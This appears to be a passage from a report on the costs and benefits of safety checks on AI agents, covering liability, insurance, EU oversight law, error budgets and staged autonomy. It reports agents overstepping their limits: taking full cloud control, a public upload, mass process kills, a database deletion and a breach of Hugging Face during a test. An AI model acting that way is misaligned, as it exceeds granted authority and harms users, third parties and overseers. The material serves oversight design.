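When the answer depends on the guesses, the team should calculate the break-even rate with both pessimistic and optimistic values. Suppose the classifier's monthly cost could be anywhere from $500 to $5,000, its detection rate from 70% to 95%, and the average loss per harmful action from $2,000 to $200,000. The classifier would then break even at anywhere from one harmful action every 32 years to nearly four a month, which is too wide a range to decide whether it is worth its cost. Most of that range comes from the loss estimate, which varies a hundredfold, while the monthly cost varies tenfold and the detection rate very little.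 The team should therefore start by finding out how much a harmful action would cost.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how one assumption can decide the result. It gave a false alarm a cost of 1 and the worst kind of miss a cost of 50, which made sending almost every action to a person the lowest-cost policy. The paper acknowledges that this ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would change the policy. Even the number of risky actions was uncertain. Of three simulated reviewers who labelled the same 125 actions, one considered 87 safe and another only 45. Hydari and colleagues suggest marking each figure on a dashboard as an expert's guess or an estimate from data, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

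### Learning from near misses

Records of blocked actions can replace some of the guesswork about what a check is worth. Anthropic has published three examples of actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to take on a role with full control of the cloud account.

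If a team reads its blocked calls and finds $k$ that would have done real harm, it can estimate how many the agent attempted:

$$\text{harmful calls attempted} \approx \frac{k}{d}$$

If a classifier detects 89% of harmful actions and catches two in a year, the agent probably attempted about 2.2. At $20,000 per catch, the classifier prevented about $40,000 in losses and cost $12,000 for the year. The loss figure may be too high, because some blocked actions would have failed anyway or been noticed in time. The number of attempts may be too low if the classifier detects less than 89% of the kind of harm this agent does.

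A year without any real catches is only weak evidence against keeping the classifier. By the same statistical rule that applies to a clean test, the agents could still be attempting up to about 3.4 harmful calls a year, five times the break-even rate. The company would need about five years without a catch to be reasonably confident that the classifier wasn't paying for itself, and by then it would have changed its agents many times.

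### Rare, very large losses

An average loss can also mislead when a few actions cause most of the damage. Suppose that out of 100 harmful actions, 99 cost $500 each and one destroys a database at a cost of $2 million. The average is about $20,500, close to the figure in the example. A classifier that catches 89 of the $500 actions but misses the deletion has a detection rate of 89% yet prevents only 2% of the losses, while a permission rule that stops only the deletion prevents 98% of them with a detection rate of 1%. The term $dL$ is accurate only if the check catches low-loss and high-loss actions equally often, so a team should calculate the benefit separately for each kind of harm.

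Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company can't survive. A $20,000 loss every month has the same expected cost as a $20 million loss that happens, on average, once in a thousand months. The company can budget for the monthly loss, but the larger one could happen in the first year and bankrupt it.

READY lets a team add a separate limit on the worst losses, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Estimating that average requires a lot of data. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to confirm each policy, so only about four fall in the worst 1%. When there are so few, they advise reporting that there isn't enough evidence rather than relaxing the limit until the policy passes.

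It is often easier to limit the damage than to estimate it. Some checks don't reduce the number of harmful actions but lower the loss from each one, from $L_0$ to $L_1$. Their benefit per call is

$$p\,(L_0 - L_1)$$

If a separate backup reduces the cost of a deleted database from $2 million to $20,000, it saves $1.98 million per deletion, whether or not anyone predicted it. At $500 a month, the backup would pay for itself with one deletion every 330 years, so the shop can decide to buy it without knowing how likely a deletion is.

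Hydari and colleagues propose a traffic-light scheme. Green actions, such as sorting support tickets, are easy to reverse, so the agent can take them alone. The agent can take yellow actions, such as scheduling supplier payments, only within fixed limits on the amount and the recipient. Outside those limits, it can only propose them. Red actions, such as writing to a production database, need a person's authorisation by default. The limits on yellow actions cap the loss from any single one, but the team also needs a running total to stop many small losses from adding up.

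### How much to spend altogether

Economists have studied a broader version of this problem since 2002, when Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on protecting information. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it clearly. An attack occurs with probability $q$, succeeds with probability $v$, and then causes a loss $L$, so the expected loss is $vqL$. Spending an amount $z$ on security lowers the chance of success from $v$ to $S(z,v)$. The company chooses $z$ to make the net benefit as large as possible:

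$$\bigl(v - S(z,v)\bigr)\,q\,L - z$$

The best amount to spend is the amount at which one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before. For the two families of curves they studied, the best amount never exceeds $1/e$ of the expected loss, or about 37%.

Suppose an agent's mistakes and attacks on it are expected to cost $100,000 a year. Spending $10,000 on checks would cut that to a half, $20,000 to a third, and $30,000 to a quarter. The best amount to spend is about $21,600, which leaves an expected loss of $31,600. Another $10,000 would prevent only about $7,600 of further losses.

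The general lesson, that spending should stop well before the risk reaches zero, applies to agents too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the model to controls on agents' actions. The 37% ceiling is much less certain. Jan Willemson challenged it in 2006, according to Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006). Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the rule holds for a more general version of the model, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). But every such proof needs some condition on how spending reduces risk, and checks on agents often don't reduce it smoothly as spending rises. If a $50,000 redesign removes all of a $100,000 expected loss and half a redesign achieves nothing, the company should spend the $50,000, even though that is 50% of the expected loss.

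Several of the model's other assumptions fit agents poorly. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) points out that the model covers one asset in one period and assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average losses. It therefore has the same problem with rare, ruinous failures. The original model also counts only the company's own loss, not harm to customers and other outsiders.

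Attackers can respond to what a company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who weighs costs and benefits to the original model. It found that the original generally recommended too little spending, and that in some cases it was rational to spend up to the whole potential loss. This matters much more for an agent that reads messages from strangers, where a fraudster who finds one weakness will use it again, than for an internal agent whose failures are accidental.

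Attacks also tend to come in bursts, so the model by Callegaro and colleagues lets a company adjust its spending after each attack. Agents' mistakes can cluster too, since one faulty model update may affect every run on the same day. A team could respond by requiring more approvals for a week after an incident or an update.

An expected shift in technology can instead reduce the best level of spending, according to *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), which extends the model to several periods. For agents, this is a reason to spend less on checks that make up for an LLM's lack of skill, but not to spend less on limits to its authority.

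The model also implies that companies shouldn't always spend the most on the most vulnerable system. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) explains that a company may get a better return by protecting moderately vulnerable information. If an agent has full access to a production database and constantly reads untrusted messages, even expensive classifiers may leave too much risk. The company would probably do better to remove that access and spend the money on agents that checks can make safe.

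## Who bears the loss when a check is missing

The value of a check depends on whose losses the team counts. The PocketOS deletion also hurt drivers who had booked rental cars, and they had no say in what the agent's token could do or where PocketOS kept its backups.

An external cost is one that a decision imposes on people who had no part in making it. A company that ignores external costs will leave out some checks that it would find worth having if it counted everyone's losses.

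### A check that pays for everyone except the shop

Suppose the online shop's agent sends ten messages a month that reveal one customer's address and order history to another. Each costs the affected customer an average of $420 in fraud and lost time, and the shop $80 in staff time. A classifier that screens outgoing messages would stop nine of the ten and cost $1,000 a month, including the cost of false alarms.

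| Per month | Shop | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the classifier | $800 | $4,200 | $5,000 |
| Loss the classifier prevents | $720 | $3,780 | $4,500 |
| Cost of the classifier | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Net benefit | −$280 | $3,780 | $3,500 |

The classifier is well worth its cost overall, but the shop pays $1,000 a month for it and saves only $720, a loss of $280. If the engineering team pays for the classifier and the support department keeps the savings, the engineering team bears the full $1,000.

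If the shop had to pay a share $s$ of its customers' losses, its own net benefit would be

$$0.9\,(800 + 4{,}200\,s) - 1{,}000$$

This is positive once $s$ exceeds about 7.4%, so even a small chance of having to compensate customers would justify the classifier. If the classifier cost $4,000 a month, the shop would have to bear about 87% of customers' losses for it to be worth buying, even though the shop and its customers together would still benefit.

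### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others after it happens. An early case about an automated system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of the first purchase, but the airline refused the refund. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

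Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of the website. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

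Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company carelessly gave misleading information to someone it owed a duty of care, and that the person reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step, because earlier law had already dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. The chatbot only gave information, and Air Canada didn't explain how it worked, so the case doesn't settle who pays when an LLM agent deletes a customer's data. Its reasoning applies more directly to promises. If the refund agent promises a customer $400 and a permission rule then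 blocks the payment, the shop may still have to compensate a customer who relied on the promise.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Under a negligence rule like this one, test results for a check can help a company defend itself, so the check may be worth more than the losses it prevents. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful.

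The award also shows how little incentive a single claim can create. Moffatt spent about 15 months pursuing roughly $880, and many customers would have given up. If only one in 20 affected customers claimed and won full compensation, the shop would pay 5% of the total losses, less than the 7.4% needed to justify even the $1,000 classifier.

### Whether the developer or the user of the model should pay

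An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with the company running it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this liability regime ambitious and rates the draft as the strongest of three current proposals on frontier AI. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model.

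The draft is not law. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Only one sponsor is a Republican, and most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

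Making the developer pay is sensible when only the developer could have prevented the harm, as when a model breaks out of a test. It works less well when a shop's agent has no refund limit, because the shop can add one in a day and the developer doesn't know the shop's prices or policies. If the developer had to cover every bad refund, the shop would have little reason to add the limit, and the developer would probably charge all its customers more.

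The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would divide the loss differently. It would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, among other grounds. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, companies using a model could be liable if they substantially modified it without permission or intentionally misused it. Even then, they could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A shop that connects a model to a payment tool in the usual way probably hasn't done either, so the bill itself might give it little reason to add a limit.

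Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and the companies that use their models. If both contributed to a loss, they would be jointly and severally liable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). An injured customer could then generally collect the full amount from either one, which matters when the other has no money.

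Under any liability rule, a court can collect no more than the responsible companies have. If a start-up with $100,000 causes a loss of $2 million, other people bear at least 95% of it. The start-up's owners therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst losses, even if they know a court would rule against them.

### Contracts

A contract can assign losses in advance. The shop might require its agent's supplier to pay for losses caused by the supplier's faults. Suppose the supplier agrees but caps its liability at one year's fees, which are $24,000. If a faulty update caused a $200,000 loss, the shop would bear the other $176,000, so it has good reason to pay for its own backups and limits on the agent.

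The other party can also demand a particular check. A payment company might refuse to serve the shop until its agent has a refund limit. The limit would then be worth as much to the shop as the ability to take payments. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Baker Botts advises companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts.

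But contracts can't protect people who haven't signed them. The shop also writes the terms that its customers accept, and it could use them to disclaim responsibility for its agent's mistakes, leaving customers with the losses. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it didn't give the tribunal a copy. The AI LEAD Act would prevent developers from enforcing terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably restrict liability, and Blackburn's draft contains a similar rule.

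### How insurance changes the calculation

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the case for a check, depending on the policy. Suppose the shop would be liable for a $200,000 loss about once every ten years, an expected cost of $20,000 a year. A classifier that costs $12,000 a year would prevent 90% of such losses. Under the policies below that cover these losses, the shop pays the first $10,000 of each one.

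| Insurance policy | Shop's yearly saving from the classifier | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cover for AI losses | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Cover at the same premium with or without the classifier | $900 | −$11,100 |
| Cover with a $15,000 discount for having the classifier | $15,900 | $3,900 |
| Cover only while the classifier is running | $19,900 | $7,900 |

With a flat premium, the insurer bears nearly all of the loss, so the classifier saves the shop only $900 a year. A discount for running the classifier passes some of the insurer's saving on to the shop. Making coverage conditional on the classifier has a stronger effect, because the shop would pay the whole loss itself if it switched the classifier off.

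An exclusion for AI losses restores the shop's full incentive to prevent them, but it can leave injured customers worse off. A shop with only $50,000 can't pay for an uninsured $200,000 loss. An exclusion also gives the shop more reason to limit the size of a loss, for instance with a separate backup, since the shop may not survive the largest ones.

Coverage also depends on how an exclusion is worded. According to Amazon, one of its retail incidents happened after an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. A loss like that would still be covered if the policy excluded only an agent's own actions, but might not be if it excluded any loss involving AI.

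### What EU law requires of human oversight

Regulation can require a check before anyone suffers a loss. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The category also includes AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. It probably covers an agent that screens the shop's job applicants, but not a refund agent.

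The text of the rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
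- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

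Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The authority requirement matters when a reviewer's manager complains about every refusal.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

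The amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) also exempts most systems already in use on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight rules for years. It would also have a reason not to redesign the agent, even if a redesign made it safer.

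Once the duties apply, a company may have to pay for a missing check even if nobody sues. The EU's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can fine these companies and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until they comply with its decisions.

### Checks that satisfy an auditor

A legal duty can produce a check that exists mainly to satisfy inspectors. Suppose a law required a person to approve the shop's outgoing messages, and inspectors confirmed only that the approval step existed. A shop that wanted only to pass the inspection would pay somebody $200 a month to click through the messages, rather than use the $1,000 classifier. If that person stopped 5% of the harmful messages, this would prevent $250 of the $5,000 monthly loss, while the classifier would prevent $4,500.

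Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so it is realistic to worry that human reviewers will let harmful actions through. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it. Article 14 of the Act is open to the same criticism, since a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still approve everything.

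A better-designed duty would require evidence that the check works. US senators were debating a version of this in September 2026, according to Reuters. It would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which might also give European regulators grounds to ask for test results.

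The shop could produce such evidence by planting 100 harmful messages among the normal ones. It would report how many of them the check stopped, how many harmless messages the check held up, and how many messages each reviewer handled that day. An outsider should choose the planted messages, because the shop could otherwise pass by choosing obvious ones. The auditor would need to repeat the test after a major change to the agent.

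Legal requirements to test can still fail to cover the harm that prompted them. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would cover only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it.

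The American proposals for government testing also concentrate on the largest developers. Baker Botts explains that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government seek to block a model only over risks such as more than $1 billion in damage. Under rules like these, federal evaluators are unlikely to test a shop's refund approvals. An insurer or a payment company has more reason to ask for test results, because it could have to pay for the shop's mistakes.

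## Keeping useful checks in place

Outside inspectors are unlikely to look at the online shop's refund checks, so whether the shop keeps them under its next deadline depends mostly on how it runs them. Several inexpensive practices can help, though the evidence for most of them is indirect.

### A named owner and a recorded reason

Suppose an engineer finds a $500 limit in a shop's payment code, and a colleague wants to remove it. Nobody remembers whether the limit was meant to stop fraud, satisfy the bank or get through launch week. The engineer can't tell whether the shop still needs it, so the team either keeps it indefinitely or removes it the first time it's inconvenient.

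A short record next to a refund limit should give the threat (a hostile message causes the agent to issue an inflated refund), the incident or estimate that justified the limit, the owner's name and the date of the next review. The owner should be one person with the authority to refuse a change, because a team under pressure to release faster can easily overrule itself. Writing the record takes perhaps half an hour, and reviewing it takes about an hour each quarter. The owner needs a deputy, or change requests will wait whenever the owner is away.

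Many projects don't record this information. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,387 files of standing instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, from a sample of 1,000 GitHub repositories. On average across four file formats, 81.2% of files had a section of dos and don'ts, but only 29.9% had one on security, 26.6% on maintenance and 18.8% on ownership or contacts. These averages give 65 Cursor files as much weight as 1,677 AGENTS.md files. If every file counts equally, the shares are about 33% for security, 35% for maintenance and 21% for ownership or contacts.

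Shanto and colleagues also studied the recorded changes to 448 of these files. The typical file had one contributor, and 40.4% had only one recorded change. So one person usually looks after each file, but most files don't identify that person.

These figures describe documentation rather than safety. A project without a security section may enforce strict permissions elsewhere, and an unchanged file may still be correct. The study didn't test whether naming an owner prevents incidents, but the practice has a precedent in running online services. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) names its author and approver and sets a date about a year later for revisiting it.

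### Central defaults and temporary exceptions

Rules are harder to maintain when several copies exist. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject in different instruction files from the same repository, and 16.1% of the pairs gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, one file specifies the tool Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while another requires Biome. This may do little harm, but the shop could lose money if its refund agent followed a $500 limit while its exchange agent followed an old copy of the rule that allowed $800.

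The shop can avoid this by keeping the limit in one service that handles every agent's payments. Hydari and colleagues recommend building such a service, recording every change to its rules, and keeping a register of the company's agents, prompts and tools. An engineer who wants a higher limit then has to ask the owner instead of editing a local setting. A shared service takes longer to build than a rule for one agent, and a mistake in it affects every agent at once. A shop with only one agent can keep the rule next to the payment tool.

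Few agent configurations seem to declare permissions. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub and found explicit permissions in about 0.5%, compared with 33% of the files that control GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs. The 0.5% figure is rough, because it represents only 31 files and the search program was unreliable. Madatha also built a tool for managing such files, and so has an interest in finding them badly managed.

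About 58% of the agent files had only one recorded version. Many were new: their median age was four months, compared with 17 for the GitHub Actions files. Even allowing for age, they changed less often, 0.4 times a month compared with 0.6. Madatha's headline result is that 10.1% of files were exact copies of files in other repositories. About four-fifths of the files in that count belonged to GitHub Actions, so the result doesn't establish how often people copy agent configurations.

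One default won't suit every agent. The agent that issues supplier credits needs to pay more than $500, so the shop can grant it an exception. The exception should cover only that agent, name the person who approved it, and expire on a set date, such as 31 March. After that, the $500 limit returns unless someone renews the exception.

Without an expiry date, an exception lasts until somebody acts to restore the limit, and each month without trouble makes that seem less necessary. With an expiry date, the limit returns unless somebody renews the exception. The shop has to keep up with renewals, and an exception that lapses on a busy weekend would hold up legitimate credits. A warning two weeks ahead would prevent most of that disruption. The argument for expiry dates is based on incentives, and neither repository study measured their effect.

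### Tests that try to get past the check

A permission written in a configuration file may have no effect. Madatha reported in June 2026 that several coding tools enforced little or none of what an agent's definition declared. A useful test therefore attempts the forbidden action to see whether it is blocked.

The shop can test its refund check every night and before each release by requesting a $1,000 refund from a mock payment account, and block the release if the payment goes through. The test should cover the customer chat, the overnight batch job and a direct call to the payment tool, because a check on one route may not cover the others. It should also switch off the checking service in the test environment and confirm that payments stop. While the service is running, a legitimate $40 refund has to succeed. Otherwise, a check that blocks every refund would pass the test.

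If an engineer removes the limit to meet a deadline, this test fails the same night. The test might take two days to write and a few hours to update whenever the payment system changes.

Madatha planted 45 violations in the tool's own test system: 10 altered files, 15 agents with tools they weren't allowed, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The controls caught all 45. Madatha stresses that this result only confirms the detectors recognise inputs designed to trigger them. Such a test can reveal a broken check, but it doesn't measure how well the check would work against an attack nobody had thought of.

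### Time for upkeep and near misses

The owner also needs time for this work. Managers have to protect that time before a target is in danger if they want to avoid the capability trap. Half a day a week for one engineer, at $60 an hour, costs about $12,500 a year, and the team also loses the features that the engineer would have built. The best evidence that such time pays for itself comes from Du Pont's chemical plants rather than from software.

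Some of the time should go to reviewing near misses. Once a month, the owner and someone from finance can spend half an hour on the largest blocked refunds, asking why the agent proposed each one and what would have happened without the limit. They can also report what the limit stopped, so that the owner gets some credit for preventing losses.

People can easily leave a near miss unreported, so these reviews work badly if they lead to blame. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* describes Google's blame-free reviews, which aim to expose faults and fix them.

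### Error budgets

Even protected time comes under pressure when a launch is late. Google's answer for its online services is the error budget, part of a discipline called site reliability engineering (SRE). Google's *Introduction* to the subject explains that developers want to launch features while operations staff want nothing to break, and that most outages follow some kind of change. An error budget makes both groups agree beforehand on how many failures are acceptable and what happens if there are more:

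$$\text{error budget} = (1 - \text{target success rate}) \times \text{number of requests}$$

In Thurgood's example, a service with a target of 99.9% receives a million requests in four weeks, so its error budget is 1,000. While the service stays within budget, releases continue as usual. When errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back on target. The team must work on reliability if its own bug caused the problem, but it may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a formal review and at least one top-priority repair.

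The target should be below 100% because each improvement costs more than the last. Google's *Embracing Risk* calculates that raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would be worth $900 for a service with $1 million in revenue. The company should not make the improvement if it costs more than that.

Suppose the shop's agent pays 10,000 refunds every four weeks, and the shop wants 99.9% of them to be correct. The budget is then ten wrong refunds. If there is an eleventh, the engineers stop work on the exchange feature and repair the checks, so managers who want that feature have a reason to care about refund errors before the budget runs out.

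Halting releases can cause problems beyond the delay. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building during a freeze, unreleased changes accumulate, and the releases that follow are almost certain to break something. It also describes a gentler policy that starts with an alert, then brings in the developers, and blocks releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

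Wrong refunds are also harder to count than failed web requests. The shop may not discover one for weeks, and engineers who want to avoid a freeze have little reason to look for them. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden a missed target. The shop could go further and have the finance department count wrong refunds. Google's documents explain how error budgets work but don't compare teams with and without them.

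### Why error budgets suit severe harm badly

An error budget treats all errors as equal, which Google recognises as a problem. It compares a contacts app that fails to display profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while fixing the problem.

If the refund agent deleted the customer database, a simple count would record one error out of ten allowed. Counting dollars would be more realistic, since a $2 million deletion would use up 83 years of a $2,000 monthly budget. But the freeze would begin only after the database was gone. Until then the budget would look untouched, and a team might see that as permission to take more risks. Google deliberately treats its availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, which makes sense for slow pages but not for deletions.

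For severe harm, the shop needs a trigger that comes before the loss. The shop could halt new features whenever the nightly test gets past the deletion limit, or whenever the limit blocks a real attempt at mass deletion.

A supplier can also change the model while the shop's releases are frozen. The shop can respond by reducing what the agent is allowed to do.

### Graduated autonomy

Hydari and colleagues propose green, yellow and red categories for actions, so one agent can have more freedom with some actions than with others. The refund agent might sort support tickets on its own (green) and pay refunds of up to $200 to the original card (yellow). It could only propose payments to a new account or the deletion of customer records (red). A refund above $200 would also become a proposal, which a person approves or rejects.

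These limits can change with the agent's performance. Hydari and colleagues suggest watching how often the agent escalates cases, how often people override it, and how many incidents have wide effects. When one of these measures crosses its threshold, the system can restrict the agent to proposals, switch to a more reliable model, or stop the work. The shop might lower the yellow limit from $200 to $50 in any week when staff overrule more than 5% of the agent's proposals.

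The harness can lower a limit automatically, because doing so risks only the shop's staff time. If 1,500 refunds a month fall between $50 and $200 and each costs $4 to approve, a month at the lower limit costs $6,000. Raising a limit increases the possible loss, so it should require evidence and the owner's approval. Hydari and colleagues don't report a trial of the scheme, but a medical pilot in Utah uses a similar one and specifies the required evidence in numbers.

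### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to people in Utah without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose from only eight creams and gels (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*). The pilot excludes people with severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*).

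ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the review at each stage:

| Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Next 400 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After the 500th | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

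To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious harm to patients during treatment, and the state's written approval.

A clean record proves less than it may seem to. As with a clean test of a new model, the true failure rate after $n$ cases could still be as high as about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from finding the failure rate $p$ at which all $n$ independent cases would go well 5% of the time:

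$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check finds no failures in 100 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. With no failures in 500 cases, it is about 0.6%, which would be 60 people if 10,000 later used the app. That might be acceptable for redness or peeling, the most likely side effects of these creams, but not for liver damage.

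Even these bounds may be too favourable to the AI system. Physicians can correct a bad prescription for any of the first 100 patients before it does harm, so a lack of adverse events shows only that the system and the physicians were safe together. To judge the system alone, the state has to count serious corrections as failures. Only the results for the next 400 patients show what happens without prior approval, and if none of them has an adverse event, the bound is 0.75%. Harm that takes many months to appear could be missing from either figure.

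The agreement target is more informative. If each patient counts once, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But the score treats a dangerous mistake the same as a choice between two suitable creams. Tired physicians who approve by habit would also inflate it, though requiring two independent reviews should reduce that risk.

After the 500th patient, each bad prescription has a one in ten chance of entering the monthly sample. A fault that caused seven bad prescriptions a month would have about an even chance of appearing in that month's sample, though reports of side effects might reveal it sooner. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before this pilot began, raised the concern that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot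 lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If all had gone well, the upper bound would be 0.03%, but KSL doesn't give the results.

The pilot's best features are easy to copy. It starts with treatments that do little harm and sets its targets in advance, and the company can't promote its own system. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay. The board had protested that the state didn't consult it about an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions.

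At the shop, finance could take the board's role. To be confident that fewer than 0.1% of refunds were bad, it would need to check 3,000 refunds and find no bad ones. The agent handles that many in about nine days, but checking them at three minutes each would take 150 hours and cost $9,000. The shop should also write down what would return the agent to full approval.

### How to retire a check

Some checks outlive their purpose, and a team that can never remove one will be reluctant to add another. A retirement procedure has four steps:

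1. State what the check is for and what its absence would cost.
2. Run the agent with and without the check on the same cases, several times each, in a copy of the real systems.
3. Put the check in recording mode, so that it logs what it would have stopped or changed but lets the agent carry on.
4. Set a date for the decision and name the person who will make it. Otherwise the check may stay in recording mode for years, costing money and stopping nothing.

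The same procedure gives opposite answers for two of the shop's checks. One repairs badly formatted tool calls. The other prevents the agent from deleting more than ten customer records a day without approval. With illustrative costs, they compare as follows:

| | Format repair | Deletion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of the check | $400 | $100 |
| Loss prevented each time | $4 | $2 million |
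| Monthly opportunities for failure | 80,000 tool calls | 250 deletion tasks |
| Break-even failure rate | 1 in 800 | 1 in 5 million |
| Clean cases needed to retire it | 2,400 | 15 million |

The last row applies the rule of three to the break-even rate. Without the repair step, each malformed call would go to a staff member, at a cost of $4. Running 500 test refunds produces about 4,000 tool calls. If the new model formats all of them correctly, the shop has good reason to move on to two weeks of real traffic in recording mode. The validator still rejects malformed calls during this time, so the shop risks only some extra staff work. If 20 of 40,000 calls are malformed (one in 2,000), the shop can remove the repair step.

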